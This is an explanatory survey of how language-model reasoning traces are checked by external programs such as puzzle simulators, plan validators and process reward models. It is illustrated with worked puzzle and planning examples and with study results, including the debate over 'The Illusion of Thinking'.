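# Checking language model reasoning steps outside the model

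## What it means to check a reasoning step outside the model

Large language models usually write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. The trace may include calculations, candidate moves, or calls to tools such as a search engine. Checking the trace outside the model means passing part of it to a separate program that applies fixed rules and returns a verdict. The program may be a simulator that replays the moves of a puzzle, a solver that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, a proof checker, or a short script that recomputes a sum.

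*What's the Plan?* (2024) includes an example of the kind of error such checks look for. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, was given the starting positions of three cars and a ferry, followed by six actions. The ferry takes on car c1, sails to another dock, unloads it, sails to a third dock, takes on car c0 and sails to a fourth. Asked for the resulting state, the model listed five statements, three of them correct. The other two were that c0 was ashore at the fourth dock and that the ferry was empty. Both are wrong because none of the actions unloads c0, so the car is still on board.

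Whether car c0 left the ferry depends on the action list and on the rule that only an unloading action puts a car ashore. If asked to look again, the model may repeat its mistake. If its new answer disagrees with the old one, a reader still needs the rules to choose between them.

Models often repeat their own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models questions about medical images. When a model that had answered wrongly solved the question again without seeing its first answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models and found that checking brought the smallest gains when models checked their own solutions and the largest when they checked solutions from an unrelated model family. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst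 at spotting errors in its own mathematics and that GPT-5 was more reliable.

Self-checking still has some value. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), corrections models make midway through their reasoning tend to improve it, whereas reviews of a whole answer mostly restate it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training can make even small models much better at judging their own solutions. A better self-check makes an accepted step more likely to be legal, but it is still an estimate, and the text alone does not show which estimates are wrong.

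### States, transitions and goals

Puzzles and planning problems can be defined exactly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem by five parts, (S, A, T, V, G). S is the set of states, each a complete description of the problem at one moment. A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the state that follows when an action is applied, and each such change is called a transition. The validity test V returns 1 if the rules allow the action in the current state and 0 otherwise. G is the set of goal states, and the goal test checks whether a state belongs to it.

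In the Tower of Hanoi, disks of different sizes start in a stack on peg A, and the player tries to move the whole stack to peg C, with peg B also available. The player moves one top disk at a time and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. A state lists the disks on each peg. Suppose a model working on the three-disk puzzle moves the smallest disk to C and then the middle disk to C. V returns 1 for the first move because it is legal, and T gives the resulting state, with two disks on A and the smallest on C. V returns 0 for the second move because it would place the middle disk on the smallest.

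A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₖ from a starting state s₀ is valid when V(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) = 1 at every step, with sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ), and the last state sₖ lies in G. A sequence is therefore invalid if it obeys every rule but ends outside G, or if it appears to reach the goal through an illegal move. The state after an illegal move is undefined, so a checker can report the first fault but can't judge the steps that follow. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a study of OpenAI's o1 model, reproduces one such report, which says that step 4 of a block-stacking plan, "stack b c", had an unmet precondition because block c was not clear.

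A reasoning trace is text that can include guesses and retractions, and a checking system must divide it into steps before judging them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) finds no principled method for doing this; most systems split the text at line breaks or similar marks. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks traces as a model writes them, also splits at tool calls and at phrases such as "But wait". It then extracts the values to be checked, using a simple pattern where the format is fixed and a language model where it is not. This is called state extraction, and a mistake in it causes the checker to judge the wrong step.

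### Four things a check can test

A check can test one step, the final answer, whether to stop, or whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Passing one of these checks does not imply passing the others.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a solution whose final answer, 45, is right although one of its lines reads 9 × 5 = 50. Checking each step catches this error, but checking only the answer does not. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives an example in which every equation is true but the answer is wrong. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which earns her $18. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The model should not have multiplied 16 by 3, but a program that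 only recomputes the arithmetic can't detect that mistake. Of this model's wrong traces on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 67.1% contained no false equation. Newer models will show a different percentage, but this kind of program will still miss such errors.

A stop condition determines when reasoning or work ends. In a puzzle, it can be a test of whether the goal has been reached. Agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop, often stop only when the model issues a command to finish. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) ran such a loop with an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that require four linked look-ups. In ten runs without outside checks, the model never issued the command, so every run ended at the 12-step limit.

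The remaining test is whether the trace describes the computation that produced the answer. A trace can fail this test even if all its steps are legal and the answer is right. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. Hegde changed the price of an egg from $2 to $5 and asked again. With the new price, the procedure in the trace gives 205, but the model's answer was 450. This suggests that the model was not following the procedure it had written.

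### External checkers and learned judges

An external checker is a program, solver or proof checker, separate from the model that wrote the reasoning, which returns a verdict on it. Afoud and Wu set four conditions for what they call a verification act:

- Externality: the verdict comes from a component distinct from the one that produced the work.
- Authority: a controlling program enforces the verdict, so the model cannot treat it as advice.
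- Pairing: each verifier inspects work at exactly one level, such as the whole request, the plan or a single step, so that a rejection shows where the fault entered.
- Bounded termination: each level has a finite number of rejections, and when they run out the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

Authority, pairing and bounded termination describe the system around a checker more than the checker itself. For example, a program that grades finished plans in a competition has no authority over the planners, but this doesn't make its verdicts worse. Externality bears most directly on whether a verdict counts as independent evidence, but it is worded so loosely that a second call to the same model with restricted input qualifies. Afoud and Wu concede that their own pilot, in which the same model judged its own work, met the wording of the externality condition but violated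 its intent.

They use "gate" for a verifier written as ordinary program logic and "judge" for a model that answers one question no gate can settle. A "guard" controls the loop, for instance by refusing to repeat an identical tool call, but does not check correctness. The 8-billion-parameter model answered eight of ten questions correctly with gates and guards, and none without them. The pilot introduced both together, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from checking.

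Many systems instead score steps with a process reward model, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines as a step-level verifier that returns a number for how appropriate or correct a step is in its context. The model learns to produce this number from labelled steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotators, automated judges and sampled continuations as the usual sources of labels. With sampled continuations, a step gets credit if solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that scores estimating this chance of success measure a step's potential rather than its immediate logical correctness. A process reward model does not run the step under fixed rules, whichever labels it learned from.

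The difference shows in the errors. On PRMBench, a test set for these models, Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95.36% of correct steps but rejected only 30.66% of incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B rejected 73.92% of the incorrect steps, at the price of accepting barely half of the correct ones. Wrong acceptances do lasting damage when a system draws many answers and keeps one that the judge accepts. Let p be the share of answers that are right and α the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one, and suppose it accepts every right one. As the number of draws grows, the chance that the kept answer is right approaches

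p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If one answer in three is right and the judge accepts half of the wrong ones, the limit is one half, however many answers the system draws. If the judge never accepts a wrong answer (α = 0), the limit is 1, and rejecting some right answers only slows the search.

Execution and proof can bring α to zero for the property they test. The rules and the input determine the verdict, so anyone who has both can reproduce it. A reproducible verdict can still be wrong, because a faulty rule gives the same wrong verdict every time.

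### What a verdict covers

The specification states exactly what the checker tests. For the Tower of Hanoi, it consists of the two rules about moves and the required final stack. A solution that satisfies it passes, even if it lacks something else a reader might have wanted, such as the fewest possible moves.

Formalisation translates a sentence into a formal language that a solver or proof checker can process. Janet's sales become 2 × (16 − 3 − 4). The wrong trace amounts to a different translation, 2 × (16 × 3 − 3 − 4), which an interpreter evaluates to 82 just as reliably. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that executing a program does not test whether it states the right problem. Bhat and colleagues use a language model to turn written policies into checking code, in one version with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.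 The proofs show that the code meets the formal specification, but a person still has to compare that specification with the policy.

A sound checker never passes a step that breaks its specification. A checker that runs as code can still be unsound. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL, the standard program for checking plans, accepted some faulty plans, and they built a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Zhang's arithmetic test passes a solution when at least 80% of the equations it can parse are correct, so a solution with one false equation in five passes. The test is therefore unsound by design if the specification requires every equation to be true.

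A check's coverage is how much of the output it examines and how many of the relevant rules it tests. Zhang's program gives full marks for arithmetic to a solution in which it finds no equation. It could read equations in about 78% of the solutions with right answers, so roughly a fifth of those solutions passed the arithmetic test without having any arithmetic checked. Afoud and Wu describe a different gap, in which no check compared the steps with one another. In one example, the agent had to find the son of an Italian navigator. Its second look-up returned the wrong man, and the third, which built on it, returned James Cook. Every step passed because each result was of the expected type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph.

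Abstention means returning no answer, or the verdict "not determined", instead of an unchecked answer. The interwhen system, for example, prints "No solution" once a model has used up its five allowed corrections.

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on programs that monitor other systems, defines three verdicts a check can return: "true", "false" and "not determined". Halfway through a Tower of Hanoi game, the claim that the stack will reach peg C is not determined. The claim that no larger disk ever lies on a smaller one becomes false at the first violation and stays false, but it can become true only once no further move is possible. For some properties, there comes a point after which no observation can determine whether they hold.

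In practice, systems easily count a claim they could not check as a pass. Zhang's program returns a pass when it finds no equations. Bhat and colleagues' checkers return "unknown" when the values they need are missing, yet by their definition a trace complies with a policy as long as no rule comes out false. Their numerical compliance score is stricter because it counts only the rules that the trace satisfies. When a system reports only passes and failures, readers can end up trusting an untested claim because the claims around it were tested.

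### Origins

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, had external checkers two decades before language models did. Entrants to the third International Planning Competition generated over 5,000 plans, and Howey and Long (2003), in *Validating plans with continuous effects*, call an automatic validator essential for evaluating them. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (2003), they explain that this validator, VAL, became possible once there was agreement on the exact meaning of the competition's planning language. They later extended VAL to handle quantities that change continuously. In their example, starting to refuel a generator five time units after switching it on overflows the tank, but waiting 6.25 units avoids this. VAL is still used today. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used it to judge a model's plans for 2,740 block-stacking tasks.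 VAL simulated each plan and checked whether it met every action's preconditions and the final goal.

Language models first used outside execution by writing programs. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write its reasoning as code, which a Python interpreter then ran. With OpenAI's Codex, this beat the much larger PaLM-540B, which reasoned in prose, by 15 percentage points on GSM8K. Program-of-thought prompting, which *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) discusses alongside PAL, worked in much the same way. In both, the interpreter computes an answer but does not check whether it is correct. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) used outside programs to reject faulty plans. A model proposes a plan, and a bank of critics tests it and sends back objections for another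 attempt. Hard critics, such as VAL or a simulator, test correctness, and soft critics, which may be language models, assess matters such as style. A reformulator translates the plan into the form each critic needs. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it, so its soundness depends on those critics, while its chance of finding a plan depends on what the model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues also argued, from tests on models of the GPT-4 generation, that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. The design does not depend on that claim, since a validator can check a strong planner's output too. Kambhampati also helped build interwhen, which applies critics to the reasoning trace while the model is still producing it, instead of to the finished answer.

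## Puzzle moves replayed in a simulator

A simulator for a sliding puzzle holds the current board, applies one proposed move at a time and stops at the first move the rules forbid. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a 3-by-3 grid. A move slides a tile into the gap from the square directly above, below or beside it. The goal is to have 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle row, and 7, 8 and the gap in the bottom row. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) used such a simulator in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* to test four language models that had no access to code or other tools.

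### One answer replayed by hand

One puzzle starts from the board [[6,2,1],[0,7,3],[5,4,8]], where each inner list is a row and 0 marks the gap. The model's answer lists 18 tiles in the order they should move, beginning 5, 4, 7, 2, 6, 5, 2, 1. Replaying these moves gives the following boards, with slashes between the rows.

| Tile moved | Board after the move | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 6 2 1 / 0 7 3 / 5 4 8 | |
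| 5 | 6 2 1 / 5 7 3 / 0 4 8 | legal |
| 4 | 6 2 1 / 5 7 3 / 4 0 8 | legal |
| 7 | 6 2 1 / 5 0 3 / 4 7 8 | legal |
| 2 | 6 0 1 / 5 2 3 / 4 7 8 | legal |
| 6 | 0 6 1 / 5 2 3 / 4 7 8 | legal |
| 5 | 5 6 1 / 0 2 3 / 4 7 8 | legal |
| 2 | 5 6 1 / 2 0 3 / 4 7 8 | legal |
| 1 | none | illegal |

After the seventh move, the gap is in the centre of the board and tile 1 is in the top right corner. The two squares touch only at a corner, so tile 1 can't slide into the gap. The simulator reports an invalid move and doesn't check the other ten moves.

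This verdict locates the fault but doesn't show how serious it is. Schepanowski and Ling gave the model the last legal board and let it try again. The new answer solved the puzzle. It was 6 followed by the same eleven moves that the first answer had listed from the faulty 1 onwards, so the first answer had left out only one move.

A neatly written trace can hide this kind of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, started from the same board and wrote down the position after every move until it reached the goal. Its eighth move slid tile 6 down one square, but in the board it wrote next, tile 2 had also moved down. The next move, of tile 1, was legal on the written board but not on the real one. The simulator caught the error because it computed every board from the listed moves and ignored the boards in the trace.

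### Outcome codes and retries

The study gives each attempt an outcome code. "Invalid move" means the answer broke the rules. "Loop" means a move led back to a board already visited in that attempt. "Early stop" means every move was legal but the list ended before the goal. Other codes cover answers that ran past 30 minutes or 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), answers the program could not parse, and refusals.

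Of these, only an invalid move breaks the puzzle's rules. A sequence that revisits a board wastes moves but can still reach the goal. The study's simplest prompt allows any valid solution and does not forbid repeats, so for that prompt the checker was stricter than the task.

A failed attempt leads to up to three retries, each of which starts from the last valid state of the attempt before. After an invalid move or a loop, this is the board just before the offending move. After an early stop, it is the board after the last move. The simulator also clears its list of visited boards. Schepanowski and Ling compared three kinds of retry:

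- "Repeat" presents the board as a new puzzle and mentions no error.
- "Specific" names the error, for example an invalid move of tile 6.
- "Suggestive" adds the length of the shortest solution from the current board, which a search program computed.

In one run with specific feedback, GPT-5-mini made 13 legal moves before its first error and six more before its second, and then solved the puzzle in seven moves.

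The test used 50 puzzles, ten from each of five difficulty bands. The models were GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Each received three prompts: one with only the rules, one with worked solutions, and one with worked examples of a search that prioritizes boards closer to the goal. GPT-5-Thinking had the best unaided score, 30% with the search examples, and reached 22% with the worked solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in total, and Llama solved none.

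Retries raised the best score to 68%, again from GPT-5-Thinking with the search examples, this time with suggestive feedback. Its successful runs averaged 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, while the shortest solutions averaged 21 moves. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached their best score, 18%, with the plain "repeat" retry. Most of their gain seems to have come from another attempt on a correct board. With worked solutions in the prompt, both GPT-5 models scored lower as the feedback became more informative.

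The 68% is therefore the combined result of the model, the simulator and the search program. The simulator corrected the model's record of the board after each failure, and the search program supplied a fact about the solution that the model had not worked out. Both kinds of help depended on checking a step, but they gave the model more than the result of that check.

### Legal moves without progress

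In the study's last condition, a program handled all the rules. It gave the model the current board, the previous move and a list of all legal moves. The model returned one tile number, and the program applied the move and prompted the model again, for up to 50 moves. No model solved any of the puzzles, although every solvable 8-puzzle can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

GPT-5-Thinking ended in a loop every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini instead made 50 legal moves without reaching the goal in 68% of its runs. Schepanowski and Ling measured progress by Manhattan distance, which adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 legal moves per puzzle on average but reduced this distance by about six.

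The zero success rate needs careful interpretation, because most runs ended well before 50 moves. A run failed at the first revisited board, yet the prompt showed only the previous move. In one example, Llama slid tile 1 to the right. The next prompt listed 1 as the previous move and offered 7, 6, 1 and 8. Llama chose 1 again, which restored the starting board and ended the run after two calls. The model had enough information to avoid that reversal, but not a longer cycle, such as rotating the same three tiles around a square, which returns them to their places after 12 moves. The program had the full history and could have removed looping moves from the list, but it left them in and counted them as failures. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the same puzzles when it could write out a whole plan, so the result does not mean that it could solve none of them.

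Even a perfect legality check can't show whether a move brings the puzzle closer to its goal, because the validity test V checks only one action in one state and doesn't measure that state's distance from the goal. In the 8-puzzle, every legal move can be undone, so a player can make legal moves forever from any of the 181,440 solvable boards. The claim that the puzzle will reach its goal stays "not determined" throughout.

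In other puzzles, a legal move can make the goal unreachable. In Checker Jumping, red checkers start on the left and move only right, blue checkers start on the right and move only left, and the two sides must swap places. A checker either slides into the gap or jumps into it over one checker of the other colour. Suppose the board is R R _ B B, and the inner red checker slides right and the outer one follows. These legal moves produce _ R R B B, in which no checker can move. To detect a lost position before play gets stuck, a checking program needs to search ahead or apply a proven rule about such positions.

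More recent models can complete long solutions one move at a time when the prompt explains how to choose among legal moves. In *LEAD* (2026), Pushkin and Abbé tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping, giving it a strategy for avoiding positions from which the puzzle can't be solved. Each call contained only the current board and asked for one move and the next board. With 14 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 completed all 224 moves in 36% of runs. This isn't directly comparable to the 8-puzzle result because the puzzle is different, but it shows how much a strategy helps beyond the rules alone.

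### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months before the 8-puzzle study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used simulators to test how models perform as puzzles grow. *The Illusion of Thinking* uses Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Blocks World, a player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

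For each move in Tower of Hanoi, the simulator checks that the pegs exist, that the source peg has a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that the disk does not land on a smaller one. In River Crossing, it checks the number of people in the boat, whether they were all on the boat's side of the river, and whether everyone is safe in the boat and on both banks. After the last move, the simulator compares the resulting state with the goal. It does not require the shortest solution.

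Models were prompted to give complete lists of moves both during their reasoning and in the answer. A pattern-matching program extracted these lists, and the simulator replayed each distinct one. For every wrong list, it recorded the first failed move and the type of failure. This let Shojaee and colleagues follow candidate solutions through a trace as well as grade the final answer. They analysed 25 samples for each model and puzzle size, after filtering out samples that did not follow the requested format.

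Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that write long reasoning traces with close relatives that do not: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without long traces did as well or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, all the models scored close to zero. The researchers called this a collapse. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left in their allowance.

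The replayed traces show a similar pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct list of moves early, then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the correct list late, after several failures. On the hardest puzzles, it never found one.

The position of the first failed move shows how far the model got, which a score of zero does not. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, its first error typically came around move 40 or 50. With ten disks it sometimes passed move 100, but with 12 it failed before move 50. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it failed around move 4. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt hardly changed the point of collapse in Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so finding a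 method was not the only difficulty.

### The replies and the re-run

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, wrote most of this comment. Its first objection is that the longer solutions don't fit within the token limit. A solution for n disks has at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of 12 disks but not for the 8,191 moves of 13.

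The token limit can't account for the whole collapse, as Lawsen acknowledges. Most models failed before nine disks, and even the nine-disk solution has 511 moves that take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen attributes these failures to models cutting long lists short even when they have room, and quotes an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". The simulator's record helps to distinguish a shortened list from a wrong one, because a shortened list would contain legal moves and then end, which would count as an early stop. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move usually came long before the end of the solution. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and reran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, and it still collapsed at eight disks.

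Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Writing the program requires the recursive method but doesn't require listing the 32,767 moves. A model can therefore produce the correct method and still make mistakes when it carries out the steps in text. Shojaee and colleagues set out to measure how well models carry out the steps, so the two results are compatible.

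The most damaging objection concerned River Crossing. With a boat of three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The general rule, as Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) state it in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, is that a puzzle is solvable exactly when

k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1.

When the boat holds three people (k = 3), the largest solvable N is five. The original test used the same boat size for larger groups and scored every answer to those unsolvable puzzles as a failure.

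The simulator correctly checked each move against the capacity and safety rules, but the test set included unsolvable puzzles. Because the simulator tests one sequence of moves at a time, rejecting any number of sequences does not show that a puzzle is unsolvable. A solver could have shown this before the experiment. With six pairs, there are 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 states to search. The grading also accepted only lists of moves, so a model could not get credit for correctly answering that a puzzle was impossible. Lawsen writes that models lost marks for recognising impossible puzzles, though the comment gives no count of such answers.

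In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. This is a fair defence of the result for those models, but the cases with six or more pairs gave no evidence about reasoning.

Lawsen found a smaller mismatch in Blocks World. The original prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the instruction would have attempted a much harder problem than the one it was graded on. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

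Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the two most disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials for each setting. On solvable River Crossing puzzles the model did well, even with 100 pairs and a boat of four. That case takes 197 crossings but no difficult choices, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back until everyone is across, with everyone staying with their own agent. The hardest settings were four and five pairs with a boat of three, which allow far fewer solutions. The model had little trouble with a boat of two, where the earlier models had failed with three pairs.

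The Tower of Hanoi result largely held up. To avoid long answers, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, performance began to drop at four disks. In most of these runs, the pair made no illegal moves but moved back and forth between positions endlessly, much like the loops in the 8-puzzle.

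### How errors accumulate

Part of the collapse follows from simple arithmetic. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the result, then the probability that all n moves are correct is

P(no error) = pⁿ.

The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, it completes all of them correctly with probability 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36, so it fails nearly two times in three. With 20 disks, the minimum is 1,048,575 moves and the probability of success is effectively zero. An even chance of success at that length would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves.

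A fixed error rate does not fully explain the Apple results. First errors around move 40 or 50 with eight disks suggest an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved only about half of its five-disk puzzles (0.98³¹ ≈ 0.53), but it solved nearly all of them. Its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

### A million moves decided by votes

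In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate model call for every move to keep the error rate from rising with the size of the puzzle. Each call contained the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve that disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which became the input to the next call. With this setup, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

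To reduce the remaining errors, they asked for several answers at every step and counted identical ones as votes. The first answer to lead all others by k votes won. Suppose that the correct answer has probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same rival. The correct answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a required lead of two votes, the chance of an error-free run with 20 disks is about 0.35. With a lead of three, it is about 0.999. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer runs would need few extra votes per move.

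The run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write a long reasoning trace, and a lead of three. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. No program checked whether the moves were legal during the run, but the result is easy to confirm because the strategy determines the correct move at each step.

During the run, a program discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked for new ones. It required a move made of three whole numbers and a position in which each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once. It did not test whether the disks were in a legal order or whether the new position followed from the move. Meyerson and colleagues found that long or malformed replies were more often wrong. An earlier parser had repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, and with that parser the first two votes were both wrong on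 more steps.

At step 10,241, the filter let illegal moves through. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In several replies, the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was actually 2. These replies had the right format and included all 20 disks, so they counted as votes. It took 18 votes, far more than at any other step, for the correct answer to lead by three. Comparing two disk sizes would have eliminated all the illegal votes.

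### When votes fail

The voting formula assumes that the correct answer is more likely than any other answer at every step and that errors are independent. Step 10,241 came close to breaking the first assumption. One step where a wrong answer is more likely can ruin a run of a million moves. If the correct answer has probability 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, voting until one answer leads by three selects the correct one only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers this to under 2%, because a larger lead favors the more likely answer.

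Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checker Jumping. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but got a few moves wrong more than half the time. With 12 checkers on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini finished only 16% of runs under the same kind of voting. GPT-5.2 finished 96% of runs with 16 checkers on each side, but voting failed with 15, where the model reached one of these hard steps. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so votes from several models might be less likely to agree on a mistake.

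Their remedy, also called LEAD, still relies on the model alone. When votes on a move disagree, LEAD has the model generate predictions of the next eight moves, some starting one position earlier, and takes its votes from those. The model often gets the hardest step right when that step falls in the middle of a longer sequence. LEAD raised o4-mini's success with 12 checkers from 16% to 56%, and GPT-5.2 completed every run with 15 checkers. For o4-mini, a 168-move solution took about 5.6 million tokens, compared with 1.3 million for ordinary voting.

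A short program could detect many of the errors on hard steps by counting the checkers. The models usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, leaving out or adding a checker in a long row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé excluded outside tools because they wanted to measure the models' own abilities, but in a working system the simulator could compute the new board, and the model would only have to supply the move.

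Unlike voting, a sound checker can also work when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, as long as the correct one sometimes appears. This holds only if the specification covers everything that makes a reply wrong. In Tower of Hanoi, up to three moves are legal at any point, and a legality check accepts all of them, including those that lead away from the goal. A stricter check could accept only the move that the strategy prescribes, but it would have to compute that move, and a program that can do this can solve the puzzle without the model.

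## Plans checked by a validator and by the model itself

A plan validator such as VAL reads the rules of a task from a file, whereas a puzzle simulator has the rules of one puzzle built in. The same validator can therefore check plans for stacking blocks, delivering parcels or any other task described in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The file lists the facts that can hold in a state and the actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is taken, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes.

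### A three-block example

Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A hand moves one block at a time, and a block is clear when nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it. The table below replays a faulty plan under the rules given in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025).

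| Action | Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty: true | C on A, C clear, hand empty | holding C, A clear |
| 2. Put down C | holding C: true | holding C | C on table, C clear, hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty: true | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A |
| 4. Stack A on B | holding A, B clear: true | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty |
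| 5. Pick up B | B clear: false | | |

The validator rejects the plan at step 5 because A is on top of B. If the plan had stopped after step 4, every action would have been legal, but the plan would have failed the goal test because B is not on C. A correct plan puts B on C before it moves A.

Mystery Blocks World is Blocks World with misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "harmony" for "the hand is empty". Changing the names doesn't affect the verdicts of the validator, VAL, so any gap between a model's scores on the two versions shows how much the model depends on familiar words.

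### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could replace the validator. They used a June 2023 version of the model, so the scores are out of date. They tested it on both versions of Blocks World, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (colouring points so that no two linked points share a colour).

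GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it in response to a second prompt. If it judged the answer correct, the loop stopped and returned that answer. Otherwise, the next prompt included the criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound program judged the answers instead: an algebra library for the Game of 24, a short loop over the links for graph colouring, and VAL for the plans. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved in each task.

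| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program names first error | Program filters 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocks World | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique helped only in Blocks World. A separate count of the critic's errors explains why.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
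|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocks World | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocks World | 0.5% | 97.1% |

When a critic rejects nearly every right answer, the loop discards correct solutions and continues to later, often worse ones. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the right answers and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, a sign that a colouring was wrong. If a critic accepts a share α of wrong answers and rejects a share β of right ones, its approval is evidence that an answer is right only when 1 − β > α. Overall accuracy can hide this failure. GPT-4's verdicts on colourings were right 72.4% of the time, but a critic that rejected everything would have been right 76.4% of the time.

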